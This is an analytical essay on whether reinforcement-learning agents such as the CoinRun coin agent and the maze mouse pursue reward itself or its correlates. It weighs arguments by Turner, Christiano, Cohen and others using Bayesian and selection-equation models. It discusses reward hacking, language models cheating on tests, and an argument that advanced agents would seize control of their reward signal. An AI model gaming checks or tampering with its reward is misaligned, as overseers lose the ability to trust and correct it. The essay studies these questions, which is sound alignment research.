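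The maze network provides a different kind of internal evidence. Mini, Turner and colleagues found channels that track the cheese and redirected the mouse by changing the activity in them. Their experiments show that a representation of an object in the maze helps to steer the mouse, as one would expect from Turner's account. But a mouse that wanted reward and expected to get it from cheese would also need to represent where the cheese was. The experiments changed where the network placed the cheese, not how much reward it expected from the cheese.

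### Why Turner expected correlates to win

Turner's case starts from what training can and cannot select for, and does not depend on where any agent went in a test. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes a hypothetical agent that gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, which is also the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

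The coin agent's training can be written the same way. The coin was always at the end, so at every step $t$

$$r_t = 10 \times [\text{coin reached at } t] = 10 \times [\text{end reached at } t],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Every policy gets the same return under both descriptions, and so every update is the same too. The training data cannot favor an agent that wants reward over one that wants the coin or the end, as long as all three play alike.

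*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a simulation. It uses GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt instead of using a critic. The policy is a table of probabilities for a fixed set of actions. The reward depends on a hidden quality of each action. Some actions also have a trait that is correlated with this quality but is not part of the reward function. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

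The simulation followed the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of an action by $1 + \eta A$, where $A$ is the action's advantage and $\eta$ is a small step size. If the advantages average to zero, the average level of a trait $z$ changes by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \eta \,\mathrm{Cov}(A, z).$$

The covariance is positive when actions with more of the trait tend to have higher advantages. The equation applies equally to traits that cause high reward and to traits that merely accompany it.

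However, this kind of selection favors neither seeking reward nor pursuing things correlated with it. Turner uses it only to rebut the argument that selecting for reward must produce agents that want reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, a comparison Langosco and colleagues also make.

Turner argues that agents should learn to pursue correlates of reward, rather than reward itself, because of what happens early in training. In one example from *Reward is not the optimization target*, a person presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts trash in a can. The update strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern recognizing, grabbing and dropping trash. It would strengthen a computation about reward only if that computation were already active. Turner answers the suggestion that the agent might start out thinking "putting trash away leads to reward" by asking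 why, in a blue room, it would not equally start out thinking that putting trash away leads to a blue wall.

A second result in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* supports this part of the argument. If none of the available actions has a trait, the trait cannot spread, however well it would correlate with reward, because $z$ in the equation is 0 for every action and the covariance is therefore 0. So if an agent never reasons about reward, training cannot strengthen that reasoning.

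Turner adds a reason why an agent might keep pursuing a correlate of reward rather than come to pursue reward itself. An intelligent agent that cares about putting trash away could foresee that pressing its own reward button would train it to care about the button instead. It would then put away less trash, so it would leave the button alone. This requires an agent that understands its own training, and nothing suggests that the coin agent does.

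*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports the order in which an agent learned to reach cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the third phase. The agent learned to seek the correlate, the corner, first, as Turner would expect, but stopped after further training on the episodes in which this failed. The experiment compares cheese with a corner, so it does not show when an agent might begin to pursue reward itself.

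The coin agent complicates Turner's account of early training because its network contained a forecast of reward from early on. The critic, which makes this forecast, trains alongside the actor and shares its image-processing layers. Training could in principle have led the actor to base its choices on whatever those layers had learned about expected reward. The permeable-wall test is useful to Turner's side because the actor's behavior did not follow the forecast, even though it was available within the network.

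### Christiano's objection

In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that policies learned by reinforcement learning probably do not purely optimize anything. But he argued that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps, should therefore favor the reward-focused policy over time.

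The objection depends on reward and task completion differing somewhere in training. Christiano thinks they nearly always will, and calls a perfect match in practice "an extremely strong condition." In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden gives the example of a system whose answers are rated by people. Such a system can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out which answer people will rate highest than by aiming at anything else.

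A small difference in reward may still have little effect. If the task and the reward seldom diverge in training, the limit that Abdel Sadek and colleagues derived for rare distinguishing levels applies here too, so a training run that stops slightly short of the best possible average could end with either policy. Steve Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, argues that regularization, which penalizes some kinds of network during training, could favor a policy that earns slightly less.

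Incomplete exploration is another source of disagreement. Some mathematical results guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions such as trying every option often enough. *Reward is not the optimization target* uses drugs as an analogy. An algorithm that met the conditions would eventually lead a person to any sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world, but people can decide never to try it. Byrnes argues that an agent's first few examples might lead it to want task completion, reward, or both. An agent that wants task completion and understands its situation could then avoid experiences that would change that goal. Richard Ngo adds that incomplete exploration can leave an agent with a goal other than reward even if the agent doesn't deliberately avoid anything.

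Christiano also doubts Turner's comparison with people. Human brains do much besides search for behavior that earns reward, so human desires for other things are weak evidence about a system trained only on reward. Byrnes would narrow Turner's claim to say only that an agent will not *necessarily* try to maximize reward, which is close to the weak conclusion from the coin test.

The coin agent cannot settle this dispute. The coin, the end of the level and the reward always occurred together in its training, so a reward-focused policy had no advantage that gradient descent could reinforce. The network is also far from a sophisticated understanding of the world. The agent should therefore run to the right whether Christiano is correct about capable systems or Turner is correct. Adding levels with moved coins made the agent more likely to go for the coin, which shows that training can replace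 a correlate when pursuing it starts to lose reward. But the coin and the reward still coincided in those levels.

### More varied training

Training on many kinds of task could change the balance. The essay *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical model that divides a language model's attempts at a task into two types. In one type, the model reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In the other, it relies on skills specific to the task. The model resembles the replicator equation, another tool from evolutionary biology. If $p$ is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, and $s_R$ and $s_L$ are the average scores with and without it, the basic equation is

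$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(s_R - s_L).$$

Reward-seeking spreads when it scores better than task-specific skills, but slowly if it starts out rare. With a gap of 0.1 between the scores, the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking grows at a rate of 0.025 when that share is one half and about 0.0001 when it is one in a thousand. Meanwhile, the task-specific skills improve with practice. If they close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common, it stops spreading.

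*Physics of RL* adds that learning in one environment can carry over to others. Training in every environment can strengthen a habit of reasoning about reward, whereas a task-specific skill benefits mainly from training in its own environment and similar ones. In the simulations, reward-seeking that was very rare at first could still dominate by the end if there were enough different environments, and the rarer it was at first, the more environments this took.

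The result depends on strong assumptions, some of which the essay calls unrealistic. The model treats reward-seeking as a single habit whose attempts do not benefit from improvements in task-specific skills. The main simulations also assume that reward-seeking scores better on average at first and carries over at least as well as the other skills. A reader objected that reasoning about reward may have disadvantages of its own. If it works only by drawing on the same task-specific skills, training might get better results by improving those skills directly. The essay proposes testing the model on small language models in which researchers can measure or set these quantities.

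Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) takes a more general approach. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Arguments about why traits spread in training, such as Turner's and Christiano's, are mostly qualitative, and the team offers its measurements as a shared way to compare and test them. It also tested the framework on language models and several training pipelines.

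Turner considered a version of this idea in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He acknowledged that if an agent is trained on both mazes and sonnets, every task might reinforce its thinking about reward, while only mazes would reinforce maze skills and only sonnets would reinforce sonnet skills. He answered that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. That is true of selection within each task, but it doesn't address whether one general habit would spread faster than many separate ones, which is the question behind the simulations in *Physics of RL*.

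By this standard, the coin agent's training had very little variety. It included 100,000 levels, but all of them rewarded reaching a coin on the right, so running right worked as well across levels as any reward-seeking strategy could have. If the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* is right, the coin agent is a poor guide to systems trained on thousands of different tasks, even if it pursued only a correlate of reward.

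### What Turner has withdrawn

Turner no longer applies the argument about early training to language models. The argument assumed that a system would know nothing about reward when reinforcement learning began, so other goals would have time to form first. But language models first learn from text that includes discussions of reward and of AI systems that pursue it, so they can reason about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner had noted in the 2022 essay that he had not yet analyzed the effect of this earlier training.

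Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. Language models may have learned the stereotype that smart AI systems always want reward, and may act on it. It also seems easier than he had expected to make a language model prioritize reward deliberately, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner still maintains that reward is not by definition an agent's goal and that realistic reward functions do not represent goals. Turner also still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a system that mainly pursues the reward signal, and has specified what published result would count against this prediction. Language models do sometimes cheat, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner classes this as finding an unintended way to satisfy the test, not as pursuing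 reward for its own sake. Under the looser definition, a model counts as a reward-seeker if it cheats because it expects the grader to accept the result and would do something else if it expected otherwise.

A model's written reasoning may not show which description fits. A model that writes about getting a higher reward could be seeking reward for its own sake or as a step toward some other goal. It could also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating text about AI systems.

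This revision does not affect the coin agent, whose network started from random values and had never learned from text. Turner's original account of early training still applies to it, and the permeable-wall result fits that account. Both are reasons to think the agent followed a correlate of reward, but neither supports step 4, because neither concerns what a reward-seeker would have done when it saw the coin in a new place.

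## The reply that a reward-seeker without feedback would behave the same way

Step 4 relies on the assumption that a competent agent aiming at reward would have followed the reward to the coin's new position. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who expects very capable agents to pursue reward, gave a reason to doubt this in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A host described a game like CoinRun in which a star is always on the right during training. Cohen said that an agent that later meets a star on the left should try whichever goal seems most plausible, the star or the right-hand side, and immediately revise its behavior based on the result. But he imagined that in some of these experiments the agent could not revise its behavior this way because it no longer saw the reward.

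This suggests a reply to the claim that the coin agent never aimed at reward. After 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, an agent that wants reward might guess that reward comes from reaching the end. It would run past the moved coin and never find out that it had earned nothing, so it would do the same in the next level. An agent that cares only about reaching the end would behave the same way.

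Cohen described an agent that misgeneralizes as not open-minded enough, because it has become sure of one goal when its experience fits two. He did not say that the agents in these experiments wanted reward. His remark removes the support for step 4 but does not support the opposite conclusion.

Cohen guessed correctly about the coin agent's setup. The policy had no way to learn of its mistake, because it received only the image and not the reward, it could not remember any visible sign of reward from one frame to the next, and the experimenters had stopped updating it. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a follow-up to the experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, describes a similar setup. Even if such an agent received the reward as an input, it would have no steps left in which to use it, because reaching the goal ends the episode.

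### Testing hypotheses about reward

Cohen's answer draws on an earlier theoretical argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which analyzes an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. In the paper's example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number from the picture and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number in front of the camera, since the two have always matched. It could test these explanations by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Cohen and his co-authors argue that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the signal itself was the goal, and that an advanced agent would therefore try to take control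 of the signal.

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen restates in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay on the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Four of them matter here:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding. In the interview, Cohen explained this as computation that looks like hypothesis testing.
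- It does not start with a large bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical signal.
- An experiment that separates the hypotheses is possible and cheap.

The coin and the end of the level in the coin game correspond to the box and the camera's view in Cohen's essay. A level with a moved coin is an easy way to test which of the two brings reward, but only if the agent sees the outcome. In Cohen's essay, an impossible experiment has infinite cost, so an agent that cannot see its reward does not meet the assumption that experiments have a low cost.

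The coin agent probably doesn't meet the other assumptions either. Nothing suggests that it forms hypotheses as well as a person. Cohen also concedes that an agent that has only seen chess boards may be heavily biased toward thinking that reward comes from winning at chess, and the coin agent has only seen CoinRun. The 2022 argument therefore gives no reason to think that this agent sought reward. The reply requires only a narrower point from that argument, that testing a hypothesis requires seeing a result.

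### How much the run to the right can show

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should change a belief. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent is either a reward-seeker, $S$, or a correlate-follower that pursues the end of the level, $F$. Let "right" mean that it runs past the coin to the end. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid \text{right})}{P(F \mid \text{right})} = \frac{P(S)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(\text{right} \mid S)}{P(\text{right} \mid F)}.$$

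The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, both kinds of agent were about equally likely to run right, so the observation is weak evidence either way. If it is far below 1, the observation is strong evidence against reward-seeking.

Suppose someone gives reward-seeking a 20 percent chance before the test, or odds of 1 to 4. Without feedback, a reward-seeker that expects reward at the end might run past the coin 94 percent of the time, and a correlate-follower 96 percent. The ratio is 0.98, so seeing the agent run past the coin lowers the probability of reward-seeking only to 19.7 percent. If the agent could see its reward and learn from it, a reward-seeker should start going for the coin after a few unrewarded runs. Its chance of running past might then fall to 20 percent, while the correlate-follower's would stay at 96 percent. In that case, the same behavior would lower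 the probability of reward-seeking from 20 percent to 5 percent.

| Illustrative case | Reward-seeker runs past | Correlate-follower runs past | Likelihood ratio | Chance of reward-seeking afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback; reward-seeker almost surely expects payment at the end | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 19.7% |
| No feedback; reward-seeker equally likely to expect it from the coin | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 11.5% |
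| Feedback during the test | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 5.0% |

The test is much more informative about whether the agent was seeking the coin or the end of the level, which is the comparison Langosco and colleagues designed it to make. A coin-seeker might run past the coin only 5 percent of the time, so seeing the agent do so would lower an initial 20 percent probability of coin-seeking to about 1.3 percent.

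Running more levels does little to separate a reward-seeker from a correlate-follower. In nearly every level, a reward-seeker will go where it expects reward, whether that is the end of the level or the coin. We therefore learn little more from a thousand runs than where this agent goes. The numerator of the ratio is roughly the chance that this kind of training would lead a reward-seeker to expect reward at the end, as the middle row of the table illustrates.

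Nobody has measured that chance. The critic's forecasts suggest that it could be high, but the actor did not follow them in the permeable-wall test. The lack of feedback does not explain this, because an actor that followed the forecasts would have stopped at the wall without needing to see any reward.

Turner disagrees with Cohen about what training produces but accepts the general difficulty. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he writes that researchers do not know how to reliably test why an AI took an action, because different motivations can produce identical behavior.

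### An uncertain reward-seeker would hedge

In the interview, Cohen had the agent act on its single most plausible guess. In his essay, he argues that an agent that knows it has stopped seeing its reward should instead maximize an average of the possible goals, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, because it cannot test its hypotheses. In the magic-box example, the agent would protect a piece of paper with a 1 on it, placed in front of the camera, and also work to raise the number on the box.

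The same reasoning can be applied to a moved coin. Suppose the end of the level is 100 steps away. The agent could reach the coin at step 60, but the detour would delay its arrival at the end by 20 steps. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent assigns to the coin being the source of reward. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, the expected returns are

$$\text{skip the coin: } 10(1-p)(0.999^{100}) \approx 9.05(1-p),$$

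$$\text{coin, then end: } 10p(0.999^{60}) + 10(1-p)(0.999^{120}) \approx 9.42p + 8.87(1-p).$$

Taking the coin first is better whenever $p$ is above about 2 percent. This assumes that the detour is no more dangerous than the direct route, and that the agent does not think touching the coin would make it lose a reward at the end.

A rational reward-seeker would therefore pass up a convenient coin only if it were almost certain that reward came from reaching the end. The 94 percent figure fits a reward-seeker with that certainty, or one too simple to hedge. A network without memory could be that simple if, for example, it just moved toward whatever looked most like the place where reward used to arrive. The reply is weaker for a sophisticated agent, which Cohen would expect to consider that either the coin or the end might bring reward.

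In the coin game, an agent can hedge between goals without feedback. One version of Armstrong and colleagues' agent tried to satisfy both candidate goals at once, and it got the coin more often than the standard agent. But separate software had produced the two goals, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would teach an agent to hedge.

### A policy with no reward input

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer suggests a simpler explanation of the coin result. Ringer asks readers to imagine training from the model's point of view. The model wakes up with no memories in an environment, takes some actions, loses consciousness, and wakes up again slightly altered, without ever encountering a reward. Ringer found the CoinRun result confusing at first, but much less so after thinking of reward as a way of selecting models. Turner also makes this selection argument, under which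 an agent that always moves right is unsurprising.

If a policy without a reward input cannot represent reward, the coin agent could never have been a reward-seeker, and the experimenters could have known this before they moved the coin. In the formula above, Ringer's argument lowers the starting probability of 20 percent but does not change the likelihood ratio. Ringer and Cohen disagree about what to expect from reinforcement learning, but on either account moving the coin provides little new evidence about reward-seeking.

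If Ringer is right that the agent ignored reward because its architecture gave it no access to reward, the result does not apply to agents that do have access.

However, a network can learn to predict reward without receiving it, as the critic does. The coin policy could in principle have learned in training to expect that certain images lead to reward, but it is less clear how this would differ from being drawn to the end of the level. Cohen made a related point about chess in the Hear This Idea interview. Some people would say that a system believes reward comes from winning, and others that it just wants to win. Cohen thinks the two descriptions mean the same thing if the system is fully convinced that reward comes from winning.

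Under the definition used here, a reward-seeker differs from other agents in that it would go elsewhere if its expectations about reward changed. But the coin policy could not receive information about reward during the test. Only further training or direct changes to the network could have altered any such expectation, so the distinction makes very little practical difference for this agent.

### Would showing the agent its reward make it care?

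In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Wei Dai described how an agent that does receive its reward as an input might come to pursue it. A curious agent would notice that this number changes with its behavior. If it had also learned to explore, or to reflect on what to do, it might consider whether to increase the number deliberately. It might decide against this at first, but a small change that reversed the decision would increase its expected reward, so training would tend to produce that change. Wei Dai thought this outcome was likely enough to take seriously, but not guaranteed.

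Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, objected that the training algorithm can reinforce only what the agent tries. If the agent never decides in favor of increasing the number, policy-gradient methods such as PPO do not reinforce that decision, even if it would have led to more reward.

Matthew Gray, who writes as Vaniver, thought the mathematics supported the opposite conclusion. He argued that if one of the network's parameters controls how hard the agent tries to get reward, the gradient should raise that parameter even before the agent has found the best actions.

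A small model shows when each of them is right. Let the policy choose action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{h(a) + \theta \hat{r}(a)}$. Here $h(a)$ is the strength of a task-specific habit, $\hat{r}(a)$ is the reward that the network predicts for the action, and $\theta$ is how much it cares about that prediction. If $A(a)$ is the action's advantage and $J$ is the expected reward, the policy gradient for $\theta$ is

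$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \mathrm{Cov}(A, \hat{r}),$$

where the covariance is over the actions that the policy currently takes. If the predictions are accurate and the agent still tries different actions, the covariance is positive and training makes the agent care more about predicted reward, as Gray expected. If the network makes no predictions about reward, the covariance is 0, as it is in the Price equation for a trait that no action has. This is close to Pope's objection.

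Turner's answer to Gray corresponds to another case in the model. He argued that once an agent has learned certain habits, reasoning about reward can become redundant, an effect called gradient starvation. An agent that already grabs every lollipop it sees gains nothing by also reasoning that lollipops bring reward. Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the network predicts this correctly. The covariance is 0.25 if habit picks the rewarded action half the time, but only about 0.01 if habit picks it 99 percent of the time.

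Gray accepted this as a real reason but thought it depended heavily on the training setup. He expected that someone could design training to encourage agents to care about reward, and that someone would try this to build agents that handle unfamiliar games without further training. Turner mostly doubted that a network would contain a reward-directed mechanism, but if it did, he expected training to give the mechanism substantial influence.

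Oliver Sourbut, another commenter, explained Pope's position as a point about limited exploration. An action the agent has never tried can become more likely only as a side effect of learning about similar actions. But he added that getting enough exploration is about half the purpose of reinforcement learning algorithms. He also doubted that the simplest methods would be the first to produce very general AI, since some of DeepMind's most successful systems use a model of the environment to look ahead.

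Adding the latest reward to the coin agent's input would probably have changed nothing. The reward is 0 at every step until the agent touches the coin, and then the episode ends, so the new input would always have been 0. Wei Dai's story needs an environment where this input varies while the agent can still act on it.

Cohen's essay describes such an environment, in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its early scores to work out what each game rewards. Critics on Twitter replied that people do this by starting with ideas about what counts as success and revising them. Cohen answered that revising one's idea of success in light of the score is the same as trying to find out where reward comes from. He also expects an agent that learns this strategy to apply it elsewhere. This is less certain, because in familiar games well-practiced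 habits could prevent the strategy from receiving any gradient, as in Turner's lollipop example.

### What a reward-seeker would do when cut off

The reply assumes that a reward-seeker without feedback would carry on competently, following its best guess or hedging between several. A commenter on Turner's later post tentatively predicted that a system that truly wanted reward might instead "get really confused" and behave incoherently in an obvious way once developers put it to use, because there would presumably be no reward signal then. The commenter thought this might even be good, presumably because people would notice.

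If that prediction were true of the coin agent, its competent run to the right would be evidence against reward-seeking. Suppose a reward-seeker had a 50 percent chance of becoming confused. Its probability of running competently past the coin would fall from 0.94 to 0.47, and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 0.49. The probability that the agent seeks reward would then drop from 20 percent to about 11 percent.

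But confusion requires the agent to notice that something is missing. The coin agent had never received a reward as input, so the test took nothing away from it. The test images looked much like the training images except for the coin's position. The prediction of confusion fits an agent that read its reward throughout training and then lost access to it, or a language model that understands the difference between training and use. Even these might not become confused, because a model could still try to do whatever would have earned reward if its developers had used the episode for training.

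In the same discussion, another commenter questioned whether reward will disappear, since developers may keep training systems while people use them. The first commenter agreed this was plausible.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which uses "fitness-seeking" as a broader term that includes seeking reward, raises a third possibility. An AI might find that seeking reward makes no sense once it is in use, reflect on what to do instead, and arrive at goals that are hard to predict. Reward-seekers that have lost their feedback could therefore behave in different ways, so anyone who uses the likelihood ratio has to say which kind they mean. For a small network that never saw its reward, acting on a fixed guess is the most plausible of these outcomes.

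### Does settling on one goal make an agent less capable?

Cohen also said in the interview that he expects an agent to lose capability if it becomes convinced of one hypothesis when its experience fits others equally well. His essay supports this by analogy, arguing that a dogmatic person who dismisses reasonable ideas without evidence will probably do so often and make many mistakes as a result. If Cohen is right, developers who want capable agents will tend to avoid ones that misgeneralize like the coin agent.

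*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the goals consistent with the rewards in training. For the coin agent, this set includes both the coin and the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that a trained agent learns one goal from the set, whereas Cohen expects a capable agent to keep considering several until it can test them.

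The existing experiments show that an agent can lose little by settling on one goal. The coin agent got past hazards skillfully while ignoring the coin. In a simplified maze from *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents took 4 steps on average to reach a goal object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, even though their training had not settled whether color or shape mattered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as approximately non-distinguishing. In these levels, an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them somewhat too early but still goes on to open chests. Training on such levels therefore does little to discourage an agent from settling on one goal.

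The harm from becoming certain too early appears when conditions change, and whether it counts as lost capability depends on what "capability" means. The coin agent kept its skill at moving through levels but earned less reward. Cohen is mainly concerned with advanced agents that have to work out new goals as they go, and early certainty would hurt them much more. None of the small game agents had to work out new goals, so their success does not refute him.

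Developers may also be able to avoid the loss without building agents that test hypotheses. Shah and colleagues' coin-seeking agent did not have to test hypotheses about its goal, because its training had already separated the coin from the end of the level.

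## What a reward-seeker could still have worked out in each experiment

An agent that never sees its reward may still have indirect clues to where the reward is. For example, it might have learned in training that success ends the game, or that opening a chest always gave reward. An ideal reward-seeker would remember such facts and use them to plan. If an agent ignored clues that would have led a planner to more reward, the lack of feedback does not fully explain its behavior. The published studies do not include this analysis, so the answers must be inferred from each game's rules and the agents' recorded behavior.

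### Running past the coin

According to the earlier calculation, a reward-seeker would skip a convenient coin only if it were almost certain that reaching the end of the level gives reward. That calculation assumed that touching the coin does no harm. This is uncertain in CoinRun, because every successful training episode ended when the agent touched the coin, so touching it might end the episode before the agent reaches the end of the level.

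Suppose the coin is 50 steps away, the end of the level is 100 steps away, and collecting the coin first adds 10 steps. This time let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to the end being what pays, which leaves $1-p$ for the coin. Let $q$ be the probability, if the end is what pays, that touching the coin would stop play before the agent got there. Skipping the coin is then better only if

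$$p\,\big(0.999^{100} - (1-q)\,0.999^{110}\big) > (1-p)\,0.999^{50}.$$

Whether a reward-seeker would run past the coin depends heavily on $q$. If it were sure that touching the coin ends the episode, it would run past even if it thought the reward was only slightly more likely to come from reaching the end of the level than from the coin.

| Chance that touching the coin ends the episode ($q$) | Confidence in the end needed to skip the coin ($p$) |
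|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 100% | 51% |

A sensible agent would probably choose a low $q$. In training, the reward and the end of the episode always came together, and the simplest explanation is that one event causes both. If that event is reaching the end of the level, the coin does nothing. But no training level rules out a game in which reaching the end of the level gives the reward and the coin only ends the episode. Even a 10 percent chance of this makes skipping the coin noticeably easier to justify.

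For a rough comparison, Armstrong and colleagues also built a hedging agent that maximized the average of its two candidate reward functions, which is equivalent to setting $p$ to one half. It beat the script of random rightward moves by 9.92 percentage points, a much larger lead than the standard agent's. The standard agent therefore does not look like one that gave the two goals equal probability and could act on that uncertainty, although, unlike the hedging agent, it was not given both goals.

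### When the episode does not end

The agent's behavior after it has passed the coin is more informative. If success meant reaching the end of the level, the episode should stop there, as every successful episode did in training. An agent that reaches the end wall and finds the game still running can conclude that it has not succeeded. Getting the coin behind it is then the obvious remaining candidate for what counts as success.

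The agent usually has plenty of time to go back, since Armstrong and colleagues give the limit for a level as 1,000 steps. If the coin is 50 steps behind the agent, going back for it is still worth about 95 percent of the full reward, while staying at the wall earns nothing.

A planner would take this into account before it reached the coin. It could try the end first and keep the coin in reserve. With the figures above, and 50 steps to get back, the expected return from this plan (for a reward of 1) is

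$$p\,(0.999^{100}) + (1-p)\,0.999^{150}.$$

If the agent expects the coin to end the episode, this beats going straight for the coin whenever $p$ is above about 0.09. If the agent expects the coin to be harmless, this beats collecting the coin on the way only when $p$ is above about 0.91. Many reward-seekers could therefore reasonably run past the coin at first, but none should stay at the wall.

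The agents did stay there, at least in the recorded cases. Armstrong and colleagues' agent kept jumping against the wall with the coin in view. Shah and colleagues published selected videos of their agent, in which the episode times out without reward. Neither team reports how often an agent turned back.

The original type of agent could have sought reward and still not learned to turn back for the coin. In training, it was never at the end of a level with the coin somewhere else, so turning back never earned it anything and no update could have strengthened the habit. It also had little opportunity to learn that success ends an episode, because the next image it saw after each success came from the start of a new level, and a network without memory cannot connect that image to the success before it.

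An agent that already knows how episodes end could make this inference without memory, from a single image of the character at the wall with the coin elsewhere. Shah and colleagues' network had memory, so it could in principle have detected that it had been at the wall for hundreds of steps. But it too had never been in an episode that continued after the agent reached the end of the level.

Staying at the wall is therefore strong evidence against a reward-seeker that plans, but weak evidence against a simple one that heads for a fixed guess about where the reward is and has no alternative if the guess is wrong. A network this small was unlikely to plan, but the simple reward-seeker is very hard to distinguish from an agent that just goes right.

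Armstrong and colleagues describe another level that does not depend on the missing ending. The standard agent stayed on the left, away from some monsters, and so made no progress toward the end. Their retrained agent jumped straight to the coin and got it before the monsters came near. A reward-seeker that could not reach the end would have lost nothing by trying the coin, however unlikely it thought the coin was to give reward, but the standard agent did not try. However, this is only one level, and the agent may have learned to avoid monsters regardless of anything else.

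### Cheese and corners

In training, the mouse's cheese was always in the upper right corner, so the cheese and the corner predicted reward equally well. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the paper on the four games, suggests that such agents go by position because it gives them a simple rule about which way to move. A reward-seeker could have chosen the corner for the same reason, so where the mouse went first is very weak evidence about whether it sought reward.

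Here too, the mouse gets a clue when it reaches the corner and the episode doesn't end, and it can always retrace its steps. In the simplified version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the maze is 13 squares by 13, and an episode stops when the mouse gets the cheese or after 128 steps. Getting the cheese on step $d$ gives a return of $0.999^{d-1}$. A mouse that checked the corner first and reached the cheese on step 50 would still get about 0.95 out of a possible 1, so a planner could try both places and lose very little return.

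The trained agents did not reliably do this. When training included few or no levels with the cheese away from the corner, they earned low returns on such levels, even though they reached the corner competently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that an agent whose goal is the corner could stay there until time runs out. As in CoinRun, a reward-seeker could also have failed, because these networks lacked memory and had seldom or never seen a corner without cheese.

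The behavior of the mouse trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five block is harder to explain as reward-seeking. Its training included many levels in which the corner square was empty and the cheese was a few squares away. Reaching the empty corner brought no reward and did not end the episode, so a reward-seeker had no reason to expect reward there. When the block contained no cheese, the cheese outside it was the only sensible target, even if the reward-seeker suspected that cheese brought reward only inside the block.

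Yet in the study by Mini and colleagues, this mouse missed the cheese in more than a quarter of runs in mazes with a fork. It was clearly less likely to go for cheese that was farther from the fork, but the extra distance doesn't explain the misses, because twenty extra steps reduce the value of the reward by only about 2 percent. A habit of moving up and right until the cheese is close would explain the behavior better, and that habit would nearly always have worked in training. This is moderate evidence against reward-seeking, and stronger evidence than the behavior of the mouse that always found its cheese in the corner.

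### Color and shape

The maze with a yellow gem and a red line gives a reward-seeker the least information about where the reward is. Only a yellow line had earned reward in training, so the agent would have to guess whether the color or the shape mattered, and the gem is as good a guess as the line.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* shows that the agent often could not see both objects. The software shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network receives it, which leaves each square in the largest mazes two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared in about half and the gem in about 20 percent. If the two disappear independently, the agent saw both in about 40 percent of levels. An agent that can see the gem but not the line is likely to head for the gem, whatever its goal.

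The agent must often have been unable to see the yellow line in training too. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the agent may have learned a way to search levels where it could not see its target, such as following the left wall. A reward-seeker and a correlate-follower would both have needed a way to search.

The follow-up experiments used a smaller maze with clearer objects, and touching either object ended the episode. The agent therefore couldn't try again, or learn that it had touched the wrong object by seeing the episode continue. The experimenters trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many went for the line and others still chose the gem.

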